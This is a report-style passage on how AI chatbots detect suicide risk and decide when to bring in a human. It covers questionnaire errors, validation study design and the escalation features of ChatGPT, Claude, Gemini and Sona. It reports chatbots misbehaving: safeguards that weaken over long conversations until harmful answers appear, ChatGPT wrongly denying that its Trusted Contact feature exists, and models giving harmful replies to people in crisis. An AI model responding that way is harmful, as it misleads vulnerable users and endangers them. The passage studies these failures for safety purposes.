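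Interviews and surveys suggest that many people confide in chatbots. One participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, described telling ChatGPT things that "I wouldn't even want to tell anyone about". *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Their most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%). About a fifth (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to watch him if his carer went into hospital.

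Users often tell nobody about these conversations. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, found that 63.3% of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 71 of the 111 users in psychological treatment had not told their therapist. People who keep their chatbot use private may still talk openly about their symptoms.

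Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29, had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist named Harry, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The conversations ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

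Her case shows that a chatbot's logs can contain evidence of danger that no clinician or relative has. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot also kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be true, but nobody can know whether her daughter would have told someone else without ChatGPT, or whether she would have written so openly if she had expected it to alert her family.

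### Careless answers and misread questions

Many people misstate their symptoms unintentionally. The PHQ-9 asks how often a problem has "bothered" the respondent, which combines how often it happened with whether it was unwelcome. Psychiatric News' *Are Patients Filling Out the PHQ Screener Correctly* reports a survey on the PHQ-8, which uses the same wording. Only 21% of 503 adults from the general population, and 12% of 349 people with moderate to severe depression, interpreted the instructions correctly. When a test question described someone who overslept nearly every day but was comfortable with it, 16% of the depressed group read the sleep item as intended.

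The questionnaire's cut-offs already allow for ordinary mistakes. Patients in the validation studies presumably misread the questions about as often as other people do, and some played down their symptoms. Researchers compared those imperfect answers with interviews, so the sensitivity of 85% at a cut-off of 10 already reflects the errors. That figure applies only if people keep making similar errors, and moving from a clinic's form to a private app can change them. It also doesn't account for patients who hid the same symptom from both the form and the interviewer, because the study would count them as correctly unflagged.

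The questionnaire's history provides no such allowance for a severity predictor, whose errors depend on what users say in conversation. If its developer trained it on questionnaire scores, mistakes on the form affect it too. Tieleman and colleagues tried to measure those mistakes by giving a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, 750 users' PHQ-9 answers and early conversations with Ash. They told it to mark a score as contradicted if the conversation pointed to a clearly different severity. They also counted users who gave the same answer to all nine questions.

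| PHQ-9 score | Users | Contradicted by the conversation | Same answer to every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| 5–9 | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| 10–14 | 178 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 15–19 | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 20–27 | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| **All** | 750 | 10.1% | 7.1% |

Low scorers make up a larger share of this sample than of the whole study. If the sample had the same mix of scores as the study, the overall contradiction rate would be about 8%.

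A score of 0 to 4 is already in the lowest band, so a conversation can contradict it only by suggesting worse symptoms. A third of the users in that band therefore seem to have understated their symptoms, though that is only 17 of 51 people. Thirteen of the 51 had answered zero to every question, and those answers could be honest, careless or evasive.

The identical answers are harder to interpret. Tieleman and colleagues note that contradictions and identical answers are most common at the two ends of the scale, where their model also makes its largest errors. Identical answers are more common there partly because nine of them can add up only to 0, 9, 18 or 27, so nobody scoring 10 to 14 could have given them. A severely depressed person may also truthfully answer "nearly every day" nine times.

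The judge was a language model that was given each user's scores before it reached a verdict. It may have misread some conversations, and it could not detect a false answer about a symptom the user never discussed. Some users may also have felt worse when they talked to Ash than when they filled in the form. The audit therefore supports the claim that the scores contain errors better than it supports any estimate of how many.

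When the Ash model gave a high estimate to a user with a minimal score, it counted as a false alarm, but some of these users may have understated their symptoms on the form. A developer who raised the threshold to remove such false alarms would miss those people. Only an independent judgement of these users could show how often this happens, because the predictor and the audit model both rely on the same conversations.

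### Words about someone else, and silence

People answer a questionnaire about themselves, but in a conversation a sentence about suicide may be a joke, a song lyric, a line from a novel or a worry about someone else. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* studied, over a year, how chatbots respond to questions about helping a suicidal friend. Such a message can contain every word that a detector is set to flag, even when the writer is in no danger.

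The right response also depends on whether the user is joking, writing fiction or worried about a friend. Someone worried about a friend may well need a crisis line's number, so showing it does no harm even if the detector has mistaken who is at risk, but alerting the user's own emergency contact would be a serious mistake. Some people, however, probably ask about "a friend" when they mean themselves, and some joke about thoughts they really have. A detector trained to ignore jokes, fiction and talk about friends will produce fewer false alarms but will also miss these people. Their number is unknown, so a follow-up question is safer than a fixed rule.

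Leaving out symptoms has the opposite effect on the score, as it did in Chen's study of Reddit posts. A user who talks about work for an hour may be sleeping badly and thinking about death without mentioning either. A predictor that treats unmentioned symptoms as absent will estimate too low a score, while one that assumes the average for its users will estimate too high for some and too low for others.

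### When disclosure brings in a human

People hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians largely because they fear the consequences. If a chatbot begins to alert relatives or emergency services, some users may start to say less for the same reason. The developer's accuracy figures would then be based on messages from users who didn't yet know the chatbot might alert anyone.

Suppose the detector finds 85% of the 1,500 at-risk users in every million, or 1,275. After launch, news of the alerts spreads, and a fifth of at-risk users stop mentioning suicide. The detector now finds 85% of the remaining 1,200, or 1,020, so its true sensitivity falls to 68%. A test on conversations saved from before the launch would still give 85%. Lowering the threshold would find few of the 300 users who stopped mentioning suicide, because they now write much like everyone else.

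The size of the drop in this example is invented. The closest real comparison is a 2011 study by Warner and colleagues, cited by Lucas and colleagues, of soldiers completing a post-deployment checklist. Those who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as those who used the standard form, which goes into their military records. The anonymous group also expressed more interest in receiving care, so people who hide symptoms may still want help. But a permanent record that could damage a career deters disclosure more than a crisis number on a screen does.

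In the virtual interviewer experiment, believing that a human was observing was enough to make participants more guarded. Users who know that OpenAI's trusted-contact feature uses trained reviewers are in a somewhat similar position, although reviewers see only flagged conversations and users choose the contact themselves.

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible responses to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three responses offered crisis resources or a human, and three continued the conversation or tailored the help. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the first group from that of the second to get a score between −3 and +3. A positive score means a preference for crisis resources or a human.

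| Participants | Preference for resources or a human |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The people at highest risk were, on average, nearly indifferent rather than opposed. Participants also disagreed about connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. These preferences were about a hypothetical conversation, and people in a real crisis may want something else. The preferences also don't show that anyone would hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot to avoid a response they disliked.

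Escalation is therefore likely to stop some users from disclosing, but the evidence gives no good estimate of how many. The effect probably depends on what the chatbot does. The therapy clients mainly feared hospitalisation, and the Kaiser patients feared overreaction and loss of control, so giving users a crisis number should deter far fewer of them than calling the police. Some users may disclose more, or exaggerate, if they learn that doing so gets them to a human.

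Clear rules might limit the loss. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* recommends that therapists explain what does and doesn't lead to hospitalisation, because clients may have an exaggerated idea of the risk. A chatbot could explain which steps need the user's consent. The study didn't test whether this would make chatbot users more open, and an honest explanation could frighten some of them. Keeping the rules secret would be worse, since users couldn't take them into account when deciding what to share, and the first unexpected alert could make many of them stop confiding in the chatbot. If alerts fall after a launch, a developer can't tell from the number alone whether fewer users are in danger or more are keeping quiet.

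## What it would take to validate an escalation threshold

To validate an escalation threshold, clinicians need to interview users, including some whom the chatbot did not flag. As of late 2026, no developer seems to have published a study that does this. Developers have published several partial checks, but even together these do not amount to a validation.

### A chain of substitutes

The severity predictor that Tieleman and colleagues built for Ash estimates a questionnaire score. That score is a proxy for a diagnosis, and the diagnosis would have to be a proxy for needing crisis care. Published figures are good enough to calculate how much accuracy is lost in going from the predictor to the score and from the score to the diagnosis.

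Of 1,000 people whom a clinician would diagnose with major depression, 850 would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, because its sensitivity is 0.85. The predictor would flag 92% of those, or 782. Its specificity is 0.64, so it would also flag 36% of the 150 who score below 10, or 54, for a total of 836. The same calculation for 1,000 people without major depression leaves 556 unflagged.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
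|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor against the PHQ-9 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| PHQ-9 against an interview | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Predictor against an interview | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The J values multiply (0.56 × 0.70 = 0.39), so each extra link brings the result closer to chance. In a group where 10% have major depression, a person flagged by the predictor would have a 17% probability of having it, compared with 39% for a person with a positive PHQ-9.

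This calculation assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, meaning that among people with the same questionnaire result, the predictor flags those with and without depression equally often. The true figures could be worse, because someone who plays down their symptoms on the form may also do so in conversation, and a bereaved person may seem depressed in both. They could also be better, because a user who rushed through the form may later describe weeks of sleeplessness that a clinician would have asked about. At a base rate of 10%, the two published links are compatible with any sensitivity from 67% to 100% against an interview, but only with a specificity between 54% and 57%.

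The evidence for these links also comes from different groups of people. Negeri and colleagues excluded people recruited because of their symptoms, so the PHQ-9's specificity may well be lower than 0.85 among Ash users.

There is no accuracy figure to multiply by for the last step, from diagnosis to crisis care. Most people with major depression don't need crisis care, and some people who need it are not depressed. A developer who wants a threshold for crisis care should therefore skip the intermediate steps and check the model directly against judgements of whether users need that care.

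### What to check the model against

| Reference standard | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported score | Whether the model reproduces the questionnaire | Whether the user has a disorder or is in danger |
| Annotators' labels on text | Whether the model finds what trained readers find | Anything the writer left out |
| Clinicians' ratings of transcripts | Whether a professional would have acted on the same conversation | Anything the user left out |
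| Live clinical interview | The user's present state, including matters the chat never touched | What the user hides from everyone, or what happens later |
| Later attempts or deaths | Whether flagged users come to harm more often | Whether a flag was right for someone who then got help |

A detector can look better than it is if the labelled conversations used to test it include only clear cases. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested the detector behind Sona, a mental-health chatbot, on conversations that four experts had labelled. The detector raised an alert for all 58 conversations with ongoing active suicidal thoughts and for only 2 of the 309 without any warning sign. But the comparison left out conversations with weaker warning signs, which are the ones a threshold has to sort. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots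 safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots' responses matched expert judgement at the extremes of risk but did not distinguish the levels in between.

Clinicians who read transcripts can agree closely and still miss the same people. In the audit of Ash conversations by Stamatis and colleagues, reviewers agreed on 332 of 343 conversations. But they saw only conversations that a language model had flagged and the safety classifier had missed, so they never saw users whom both systems missed. The researchers therefore call their rate of missed cases a lower bound.

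Later deaths are the least ambiguous standard but the hardest to use. They are so rare that, according to research cited by Elbarbary and colleagues, most models that predict suicide death have a positive predictive value of 1% or less.

A live interview is the best of these for validating an escalation threshold because it can uncover danger that the chatbot conversation didn't show. It still fails if a user hides the same thoughts from both the chatbot and the clinician.

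### Agreement on simulated conversations

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most developed public tests of how chatbots handle suicide risk. The company Spring Health built the test, VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), which involves no real users. One language model plays a user with a scripted level of risk and talks to the chatbot under test. Another model, the judge, grades the chatbot's replies on five criteria, such as whether it noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human help.

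In a pilot with 15 clinicians, the judge gave the same rating as a clinician 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the criterion, and tended to be more lenient. Spring Health then revised the scoring guide and trained the raters. In the 2026 validation study, Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations from 10 invented users, and three of six clinicians rated each conversation. Spring Health employed all six clinicians and funded the study.

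The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the main judge model agreed with their majority view at 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In 63 of the clinicians' 229 disagreements, one called a chatbot's behaviour best practice and another said it had high potential for harm. The four judge models the researchers tried gave the harmful rating in 77% to 85% of the cases where the clinicians' majority did.

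These are good results for an automated marker, and the test finds real faults. In 144 of 270 ratings on asking about risk, clinicians chose the harmful category because the chatbot had never established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. But the study grades what chatbots say, so a chatbot could score well without having an escalation threshold.

The same conversations also couldn't be used to set a threshold. A simulated user's true risk is whatever the prompt specifies, so there is nobody to interview to check it. Clinicians judged the simulated user to be at no risk in only 14% of ratings. In a real product, nearly everyone may be at no risk, and false alarms among those users determine the workload. The simulated users were also supposed to vary in how openly they disclosed suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 37% of the time. People who say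 very little are the hardest to detect, and the test may not represent them well. Bentley and colleagues say that they don't yet know whether the results generalise to real conversations.

### The closest clinical checks

Most research on generative AI and suicide risk has the same limitation. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, reports that 13 of 15 studies used simulated cases or social media posts. For depression and anxiety, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (2026) reports sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.93 for generative models, but these measure performance on screening and classification tasks, not decisions to escalate.

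Some studies use diagnoses. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to turn a depression questionnaire into an interview, then compared the model's scores with actual diagnoses. The model underestimated depression risk on average. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (2025) relied on diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them, which may be old or misremembered. In both studies the model asked about symptoms, so neither tests estimates made from ordinary conversation.

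Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues came closer to that in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026). They gave five language models the transcripts of interviews in which 555 adults described stressful experiences. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms, and clinicians diagnosed the same people separately with the SCID. The best model's accuracy for depression was 0.86, but only 81 of the 555 had depression, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 0.85. For anxiety disorders, the best accuracy was 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 for always answering "no".

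When one of these models missed an anxiety disorder or PTSD, its written explanation often mentioned symptoms alongside good coping or supportive friends. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. If they do, a chatbot could overlook a user who is ill but still able to work.

The Sona study is the only one of these to follow a live chatbot's alerts with clinical contact. Its second phase covered 650 American adults with at least mild symptoms. After each conversation ended, a language model screened it for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others, and any such sign triggered an alert to a clinician. Any score above zero on item 9 of the PHQ-9 also triggered an alert. Over 30 days, 172 people triggered 284 alerts, 50 of which came from conversations.

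Clinicians reached only 73 of the 172. They completed 71 Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) assessments, 21 of them after a conversation alert. Of the 71 assessments, 30 were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and one was positive with current suicidal thoughts. The person with current thoughts was identified through item 9, not a conversation.

This shows that a company can connect alerts to clinicians quickly, but it doesn't validate the detector. The ASQ is itself a screening tool, and the clinicians knew that an alert had prompted the call. Above all, nobody interviewed a random sample of users who had triggered no alert, so Glasner and colleagues can't estimate how many people the system missed, which they acknowledge.

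### Designing the missing study

A proper study would start by defining the decision. For a live handover, this might be whether a clinician who spoke to the user that day would want a human involved at once. The developer would finalize the model, its instructions, the period of conversation it reads and the threshold before seeing any results from the clinicians' interviews. The study would have to test the threshold on new users, because testing it on the people used to choose it would overstate its accuracy.

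Clinicians would interview flagged users and a random sample of unflagged ones. Some of the PHQ-9 studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled used this design, with interviews for everyone who screened positive and a random subset of the rest. The analysis must then weight each interviewee by the number of users they represent.

Suppose a chatbot flags 2,000 of its 100,000 users. Clinicians interview 500 flagged users, each representing 4, and 2,000 unflagged users, each representing 49. They find that 150 of the flagged interviewees and 3 of the unflagged interviewees are in danger.

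| | People found in danger | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 3 | 49 | 147 |

The estimated sensitivity is 600 / 747, or 80%. Without the weights, it would seem to be 150 / 153, or 98%. The weighted estimate is fragile, because finding one more case in the unflagged group would lower it to 75%.

The interviewers shouldn't know whom the model flagged, so the study has to mix flagged and unflagged users in one list and withhold the transcripts from the interviewers. The two-week gap allowed in the PHQ-9 studies is far too long for assessing suicidal danger, so clinicians should call the same day if possible and ask how the person felt during the chatbot conversation as well as how they feel now.

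Refusals could distort the results more than any of this. If the people in most danger avoid the call, the study will understate the number of missed cases. Sona's team reached 31% of flagged participants by telephone in the first phase, and 42% in the second, after adding text messages. Researchers should at least compare the model's estimates for people who took part with those for people who didn't.

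### How many interviews

Estimating sensitivity takes a certain number of people who are truly at risk, however many others are in the study. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around a sensitivity *p*, the number of true cases is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

With *p* = 0.85 and *d* = 0.05, this gives 196. The number of interviews then depends on the base rate.

| Base rate | Interviews needed to find 196 cases |
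|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 5% | 3,920 |
| 1% | 19,600 |
| 0.15% | about 130,000 |

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users. At 45 minutes per interview, one clinician working full-time would need almost 50 years to conduct those interviews.

Interviewing mainly flagged users saves less work than one might expect, because measuring how many at-risk people the detector misses still requires many interviews with unflagged users. A detector with a sensitivity of 85% whose flags are right half the time would have flagged about 167 of the 196 cases. Clinicians could find those cases, and measure how many flags are correct, with about 330 interviews. The other 29 cases would be among the unflagged users, where only about one person in 4,400 is at risk, so finding them by random search would still take almost 130,000 interviews.

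A different source of information can help locate the missed cases. Suppose unflagged users also answered a short written questionnaire about suicide, which picked out 70% of the missed cases and 5% of everyone else. About one in 320 of the people it picked out would be at risk, so clinicians could find 20 missed cases with about 6,400 interviews instead of 89,000. They would still need to interview a random sample of the users it didn't pick out, since some people hide suicidal thoughts from both the chatbot and the questionnaire.

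Validation could sensibly begin with a mental-health product that has a base rate near 5%. This would take almost 4,000 interviews, which is a lot for one company, but researchers have interviewed 11,234 people in the semi-structured studies of the PHQ-9 alone. The result would apply to that product and not to a general chatbot.

A separate estimate for each of four subgroups would require 196 cases per group. With 49 cases per group, the margin would widen to 10 points, still narrow enough to reveal a large gap. The validation study should report sensitivity and specificity for each group, not just accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that one model's accuracy for depression was 0.91 among men and 0.82 among women, but that difference could arise simply because fewer of the men were depressed.

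### Helping the people the study finds

Researchers who find someone in danger have to help, even if this complicates the results. Sona's protocol is a workable model. A user who screened positive on item 9 immediately saw crisis numbers, and in the second phase a clinician first tried to reach the user an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert. If the ASQ was positive, the clinician offered a fuller safety assessment and, where needed, a safety plan. When someone might be in immediate danger, a colleague could call the person's emergency contact or ask local services for a welfare check.

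The team needed that last step once. A participant who had not responded to earlier attempts at contact described a concrete suicide plan by text message, then declined to make a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and called the county crisis service, which involved the police. The participant denied suicidal intent to the police and was not taken to hospital. A research interviewer would have recorded a different answer before the police arrived than after.

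The study should have a separate safety team that can act at once, while the interviewer records a judgement before learning the model's estimate. The team has to work at weekends, because Sona's clinicians covered only five days a week and 8 of the 50 conversation alerts came outside those hours. It also has to protect users the chatbot didn't flag, since the study is partly meant to find people in danger whom the chatbot missed.

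Offering help also affects what people disclose. Sona told participants in advance that a clinician might call, and Glasner and colleagues suspect that some understated their suicidal thoughts as a result. Even so, several of the seven people they later interviewed were surprised to hear from a human, and one wanted a clear page about this at sign-up instead of a line in the terms of service. Researchers could limit the effect by inviting people to a research interview only after the conversation, but they would still have to tell them beforehand about any safety calls.

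### When the model changes

The PHQ-9's questions have stayed the same since 2001, so researchers can combine studies from different decades. But a language model may change several times during a validation study, and even small changes can matter.

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 880 combinations of model, instructions and scoring method rate the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Two models had almost identical AUCs, 0.81 and 0.80, but flagged very different numbers of people at a cut-off of 10. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, one model flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while the other flagged 80 and missed 1.

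Even a change that seems technical can alter the results. When Lin ran one of the models in compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed. The models were small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better and disagreed less, so the leading models may be steadier, but a developer would have to check. Lin advises treating the system as a new instrument that needs revalidation after any change of model, software or wording.

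Repeating thousands of interviews after every update is impractical, but a developer could partly replace them by keeping the original study's conversations and interview results, with participants' consent, and running each new version on those conversations. This would quickly reveal a large loss of accuracy, as long as nobody had used the same conversations to tune the model.

It could also run the old and new versions side by side on current conversations. When both make the same decision about a user, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the users they classify differently. Clinicians could interview a random sample of those users. If the versions classified 500 of 100,000 users differently, this would take a few hundred interviews at most.

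Monitoring the number of alerts is easier still, and a sudden jump would show that the threshold has in effect moved. A steady number is less reassuring, because the model may be flagging different people. When Lin made reasonably accurate models flag equal numbers of people, pairs of models still disagreed on whether to flag 18% of participants. Resetting thresholds using 40 newly labelled people raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but pairs of models still disagreed on one person in five.

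None of these checks covers a change in the chatbot that talks to users. If a new version asks more questions or seems colder, people will tell it different things, and stored conversations can't show what they would say. The developer would then need new interviews, as it would after launching in another language or attracting a different group of users. Interviewing a small random sample of users every month, including unflagged ones, would also give some warning of unplanned changes.

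## How deployed chatbots decide when to bring in a human

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the kind of conversation that makes their chatbots point users to human help. Their descriptions don't include a numerical threshold or the detector's error rates, both of which a clinic can look up for the PHQ-9. The companies do publish the steps that follow detection, and outside researchers have tested how chatbots reply to users in crisis.

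### Trusted Contact, step by step

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026, goes further than showing a crisis line, because it can alert someone else. According to OpenAI, it works as follows:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that indicates "a serious safety concern".
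3. If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text or in-app message.

The message includes the general reason and a request that the contact check in, but no chat details. The sample in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* names the user and mentions a conversation about suicide.

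The published trigger is no more precise than "a serious safety concern", and the sources describe that concern differently. The launch announcement refers to self-harm, while the help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers to suicide. Someone who cuts themselves with no wish to die fits the first description but perhaps not the second. The announcement acknowledges that a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing, but it gives no figures for at-risk users the detector misses, flags the reviewers reject, or notices that turn out to be mistaken.

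OpenAI has disclosed a little more about a different detector, which blocks replies that break ChatGPT's safety rules. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that this detector had sometimes let harmful content through because it underestimated severity, and that OpenAI was tuning the thresholds. It also said ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, the chatbot might mention a suicide hotline when a user first expresses intent, then give a harmful answer many messages later. A threshold that works in short test conversations may therefore work less well for the users who talk to the chatbot most.

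### A feature that few users may find

Trusted Contact does nothing for users who haven't set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee's editor and several other ChatGPT users said the app had never told them about the feature. A colleague then opened a new account and started a voice conversation, but the app still didn't mention it. When she asked about it by name, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app and acknowledged the feature only when pressed.

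The feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, which may explain part of this. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up if a user seems suicidal in a typed conversation. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

The number of users who add a trusted contact could matter more than the detector's threshold. Suppose one in ten at-risk users has added a contact, the detector flags 85% of those users, and reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags. Contacts would then hear about fewer than 8 in 100 at-risk users (0.10 × 0.85 × 0.90). A perfect detector would raise that only to 9, while doubling the share of users with a contact would raise it to about 15.

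Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the feature should ideally be offered to everyone before an emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for something similar, so that they could choose a contact while thinking clearly. But the psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and that those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to name a contact. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, fear of being a burden was also the most common reason for confiding in AI, so some of the users who rely most on a chatbot may be the least likely to sign up.

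### Where the resemblance to screening ends

As in questionnaire screening, a quick automated check comes first, and a person then reviews the positives. The detector can flag too many people because reviewers can dismiss false alarms, but they can't catch anyone it misses.

But a clinician following up a positive PHQ-9 talks to the patient. If Ruth's form shows one point on item 9, the clinician can ask what she meant by it and whether she feels that way now. OpenAI doesn't describe its reviewers as contacting the user, so they presumably judge from what the user has already typed. They can catch a detector's misreading of a song lyric, but they can't learn of a danger the user never mentioned.

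The second stage also has a different result. In a clinic, someone who can provide or arrange care makes a diagnosis or decides on treatment, whereas Trusted Contact sends a message to a friend or relative, who gets a link to expert guidance and has to decide what to do next. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service or a substitute for mental health care.

Trusted Contact has the clear advantage of speed. Suicidal states can pass within hours, so a review in under an hour may reach someone during the crisis, while an assessment at the next appointment usually comes after it has passed.

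### Banners and alerts in other chatbots

Anthropic says that a small AI model scans conversations with its chatbot, Claude, on Claude.ai for signs that a user may need support. If the model finds such signs, a banner appears with links to crisis services. This detector is separate from Claude, which can also recommend help in its own replies. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis, and stayed on the crisis when they tried to change the subject.

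The banner's trigger is deliberately broad. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm protocol covers users who may be having suicidal thoughts, users who want to help someone else, and fiction that centres on suicide. The banner shows the helpline number to both a novelist and a user in danger, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. That is reasonable for a banner, which only briefly annoys the novelist, but the same trigger would be far too broad for alerting relatives.

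Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone who could use it. After the banner appears, it won't appear again for about two hours. This pause protects users who repeatedly set off false alarms, but it also means that someone whose condition worsens an hour later won't see a second banner, although Claude can still suggest a helpline.

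*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of response in Google's chatbot Gemini. When a user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel. Signs of a possible suicide or self-harm crisis bring up a different panel that lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline at one touch. That option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so a missed second warning matters less than it would if the panel disappeared. Google also promised $30 million over three years to crisis helplines, which will have to answer any extra calls.

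Mental-health apps can alert clinical staff when they detect risk, as Sona did in its study. Sona's rule for PHQ-9 item 9 is the only trigger in the table below that uses a questionnaire score, and it does not use the PHQ-9 total.

| System | Published trigger | Human involvement before the action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern | Trained reviewers read the case | Message to a person the user named |
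| Claude banner | Possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, concern for someone else, or fiction on the subject | None described | Links to crisis services |
| Gemini, first level | Possible need for mental health information | None described | "Help is available" panel |
| Gemini, second level | Possible suicide or self-harm crisis | None described | One-touch hotline access |
| Sona, in its study | Item 9 above zero, or warning signs in a conversation | A clinician receives the alert | Attempt to reach the user |

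The companies have in effect set a separate threshold for each action, as the cost rule recommends. Actions that do little harm when triggered by mistake have broad triggers and no human review, while Trusted Contact, which can expose a secret, has a narrower trigger and requires human review. But without error rates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the thresholds are set correctly.

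### What an early test seemed to show about PHQ-9 scores

One early study, Heston's *Evaluating Risk Progression in Mental Health Chatbots Using Escalating Prompts* (2023), expressed chatbots' behaviour as PHQ-9 scores. In September 2023, Heston tested 25 mental-health agents that members of the public had built on ChatGPT 3.5. He gave each one the nine PHQ-9 symptoms in order, one per message, always described as happening "nearly every day", so each message added 3 points to an imaginary user's score.

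On average, the agents first recommended talking to a human at message 3.92, equivalent to a PHQ-9 score of about 12. They stopped the conversation and firmly told the user to get help at message 8.32, equivalent to a score of about 25. Only two agents gave a suicide hotline at that point, and 22 resumed chatting when the user ignored the advice.

These averages probably aren't thresholds. The median agent first recommended a human at the second message, when the score was 6, and a few agents that did so much later raised the average. The score of 25 is even weaker evidence of a threshold, because the question about death and self-harm (item 9) always came last. An agent that ignored severity and reacted only to that question would also have stopped at the end.

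Heston's other test points to that explanation. It used four messages, from "I am depressed" to "I have a stockpile of pills", and the typical agent stopped at the message about pills. The shutdown messages were so similar that he attributed them to safeguards built into ChatGPT itself. To separate the effect of severity from that of suicidal content, he would have had to vary the order of the symptoms and see whether an agent stopped at item 9 even when it came first.

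Heston counted a resumed conversation as a failure, though he acknowledged that nobody knew whether continuing to talk raises or lowers the risk of self-harm. Companies have since moved away from ending the conversation. Anthropic, for example, says in its protocol that Claude should stay supportive while encouraging the user to contact a human, because isolation can make a crisis worse.

### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

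*Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, found that a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond badly. The researchers collected more than 239,000 user messages from 12 public datasets and selected 2,046 to test five language models. The messages covered six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts. Each model answered every message three times, and another language model rated the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using instructions written with mental health experts.

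To sort the messages by type of crisis, the researchers compared three models with human experts on 206 examples. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts best, so they used it to label the whole test set. Yet when GPT-4o-mini answered the same kind of message, it was one of three models with markedly higher rates of harmful replies. GPT-5-nano, which had agreed with the experts less closely, gave very few harmful replies.

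The labelling instructions defined each crisis and gave examples, but a model answering a user got neither. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have missed some crises when it wasn't told to look for them. Either way, a developer can't infer how well a chatbot will respond from how well its model classifies messages. All five models also handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports the same weakness in tests by the company Mpathic, which used 300 clinician-designed, role-played conversations about suicide.

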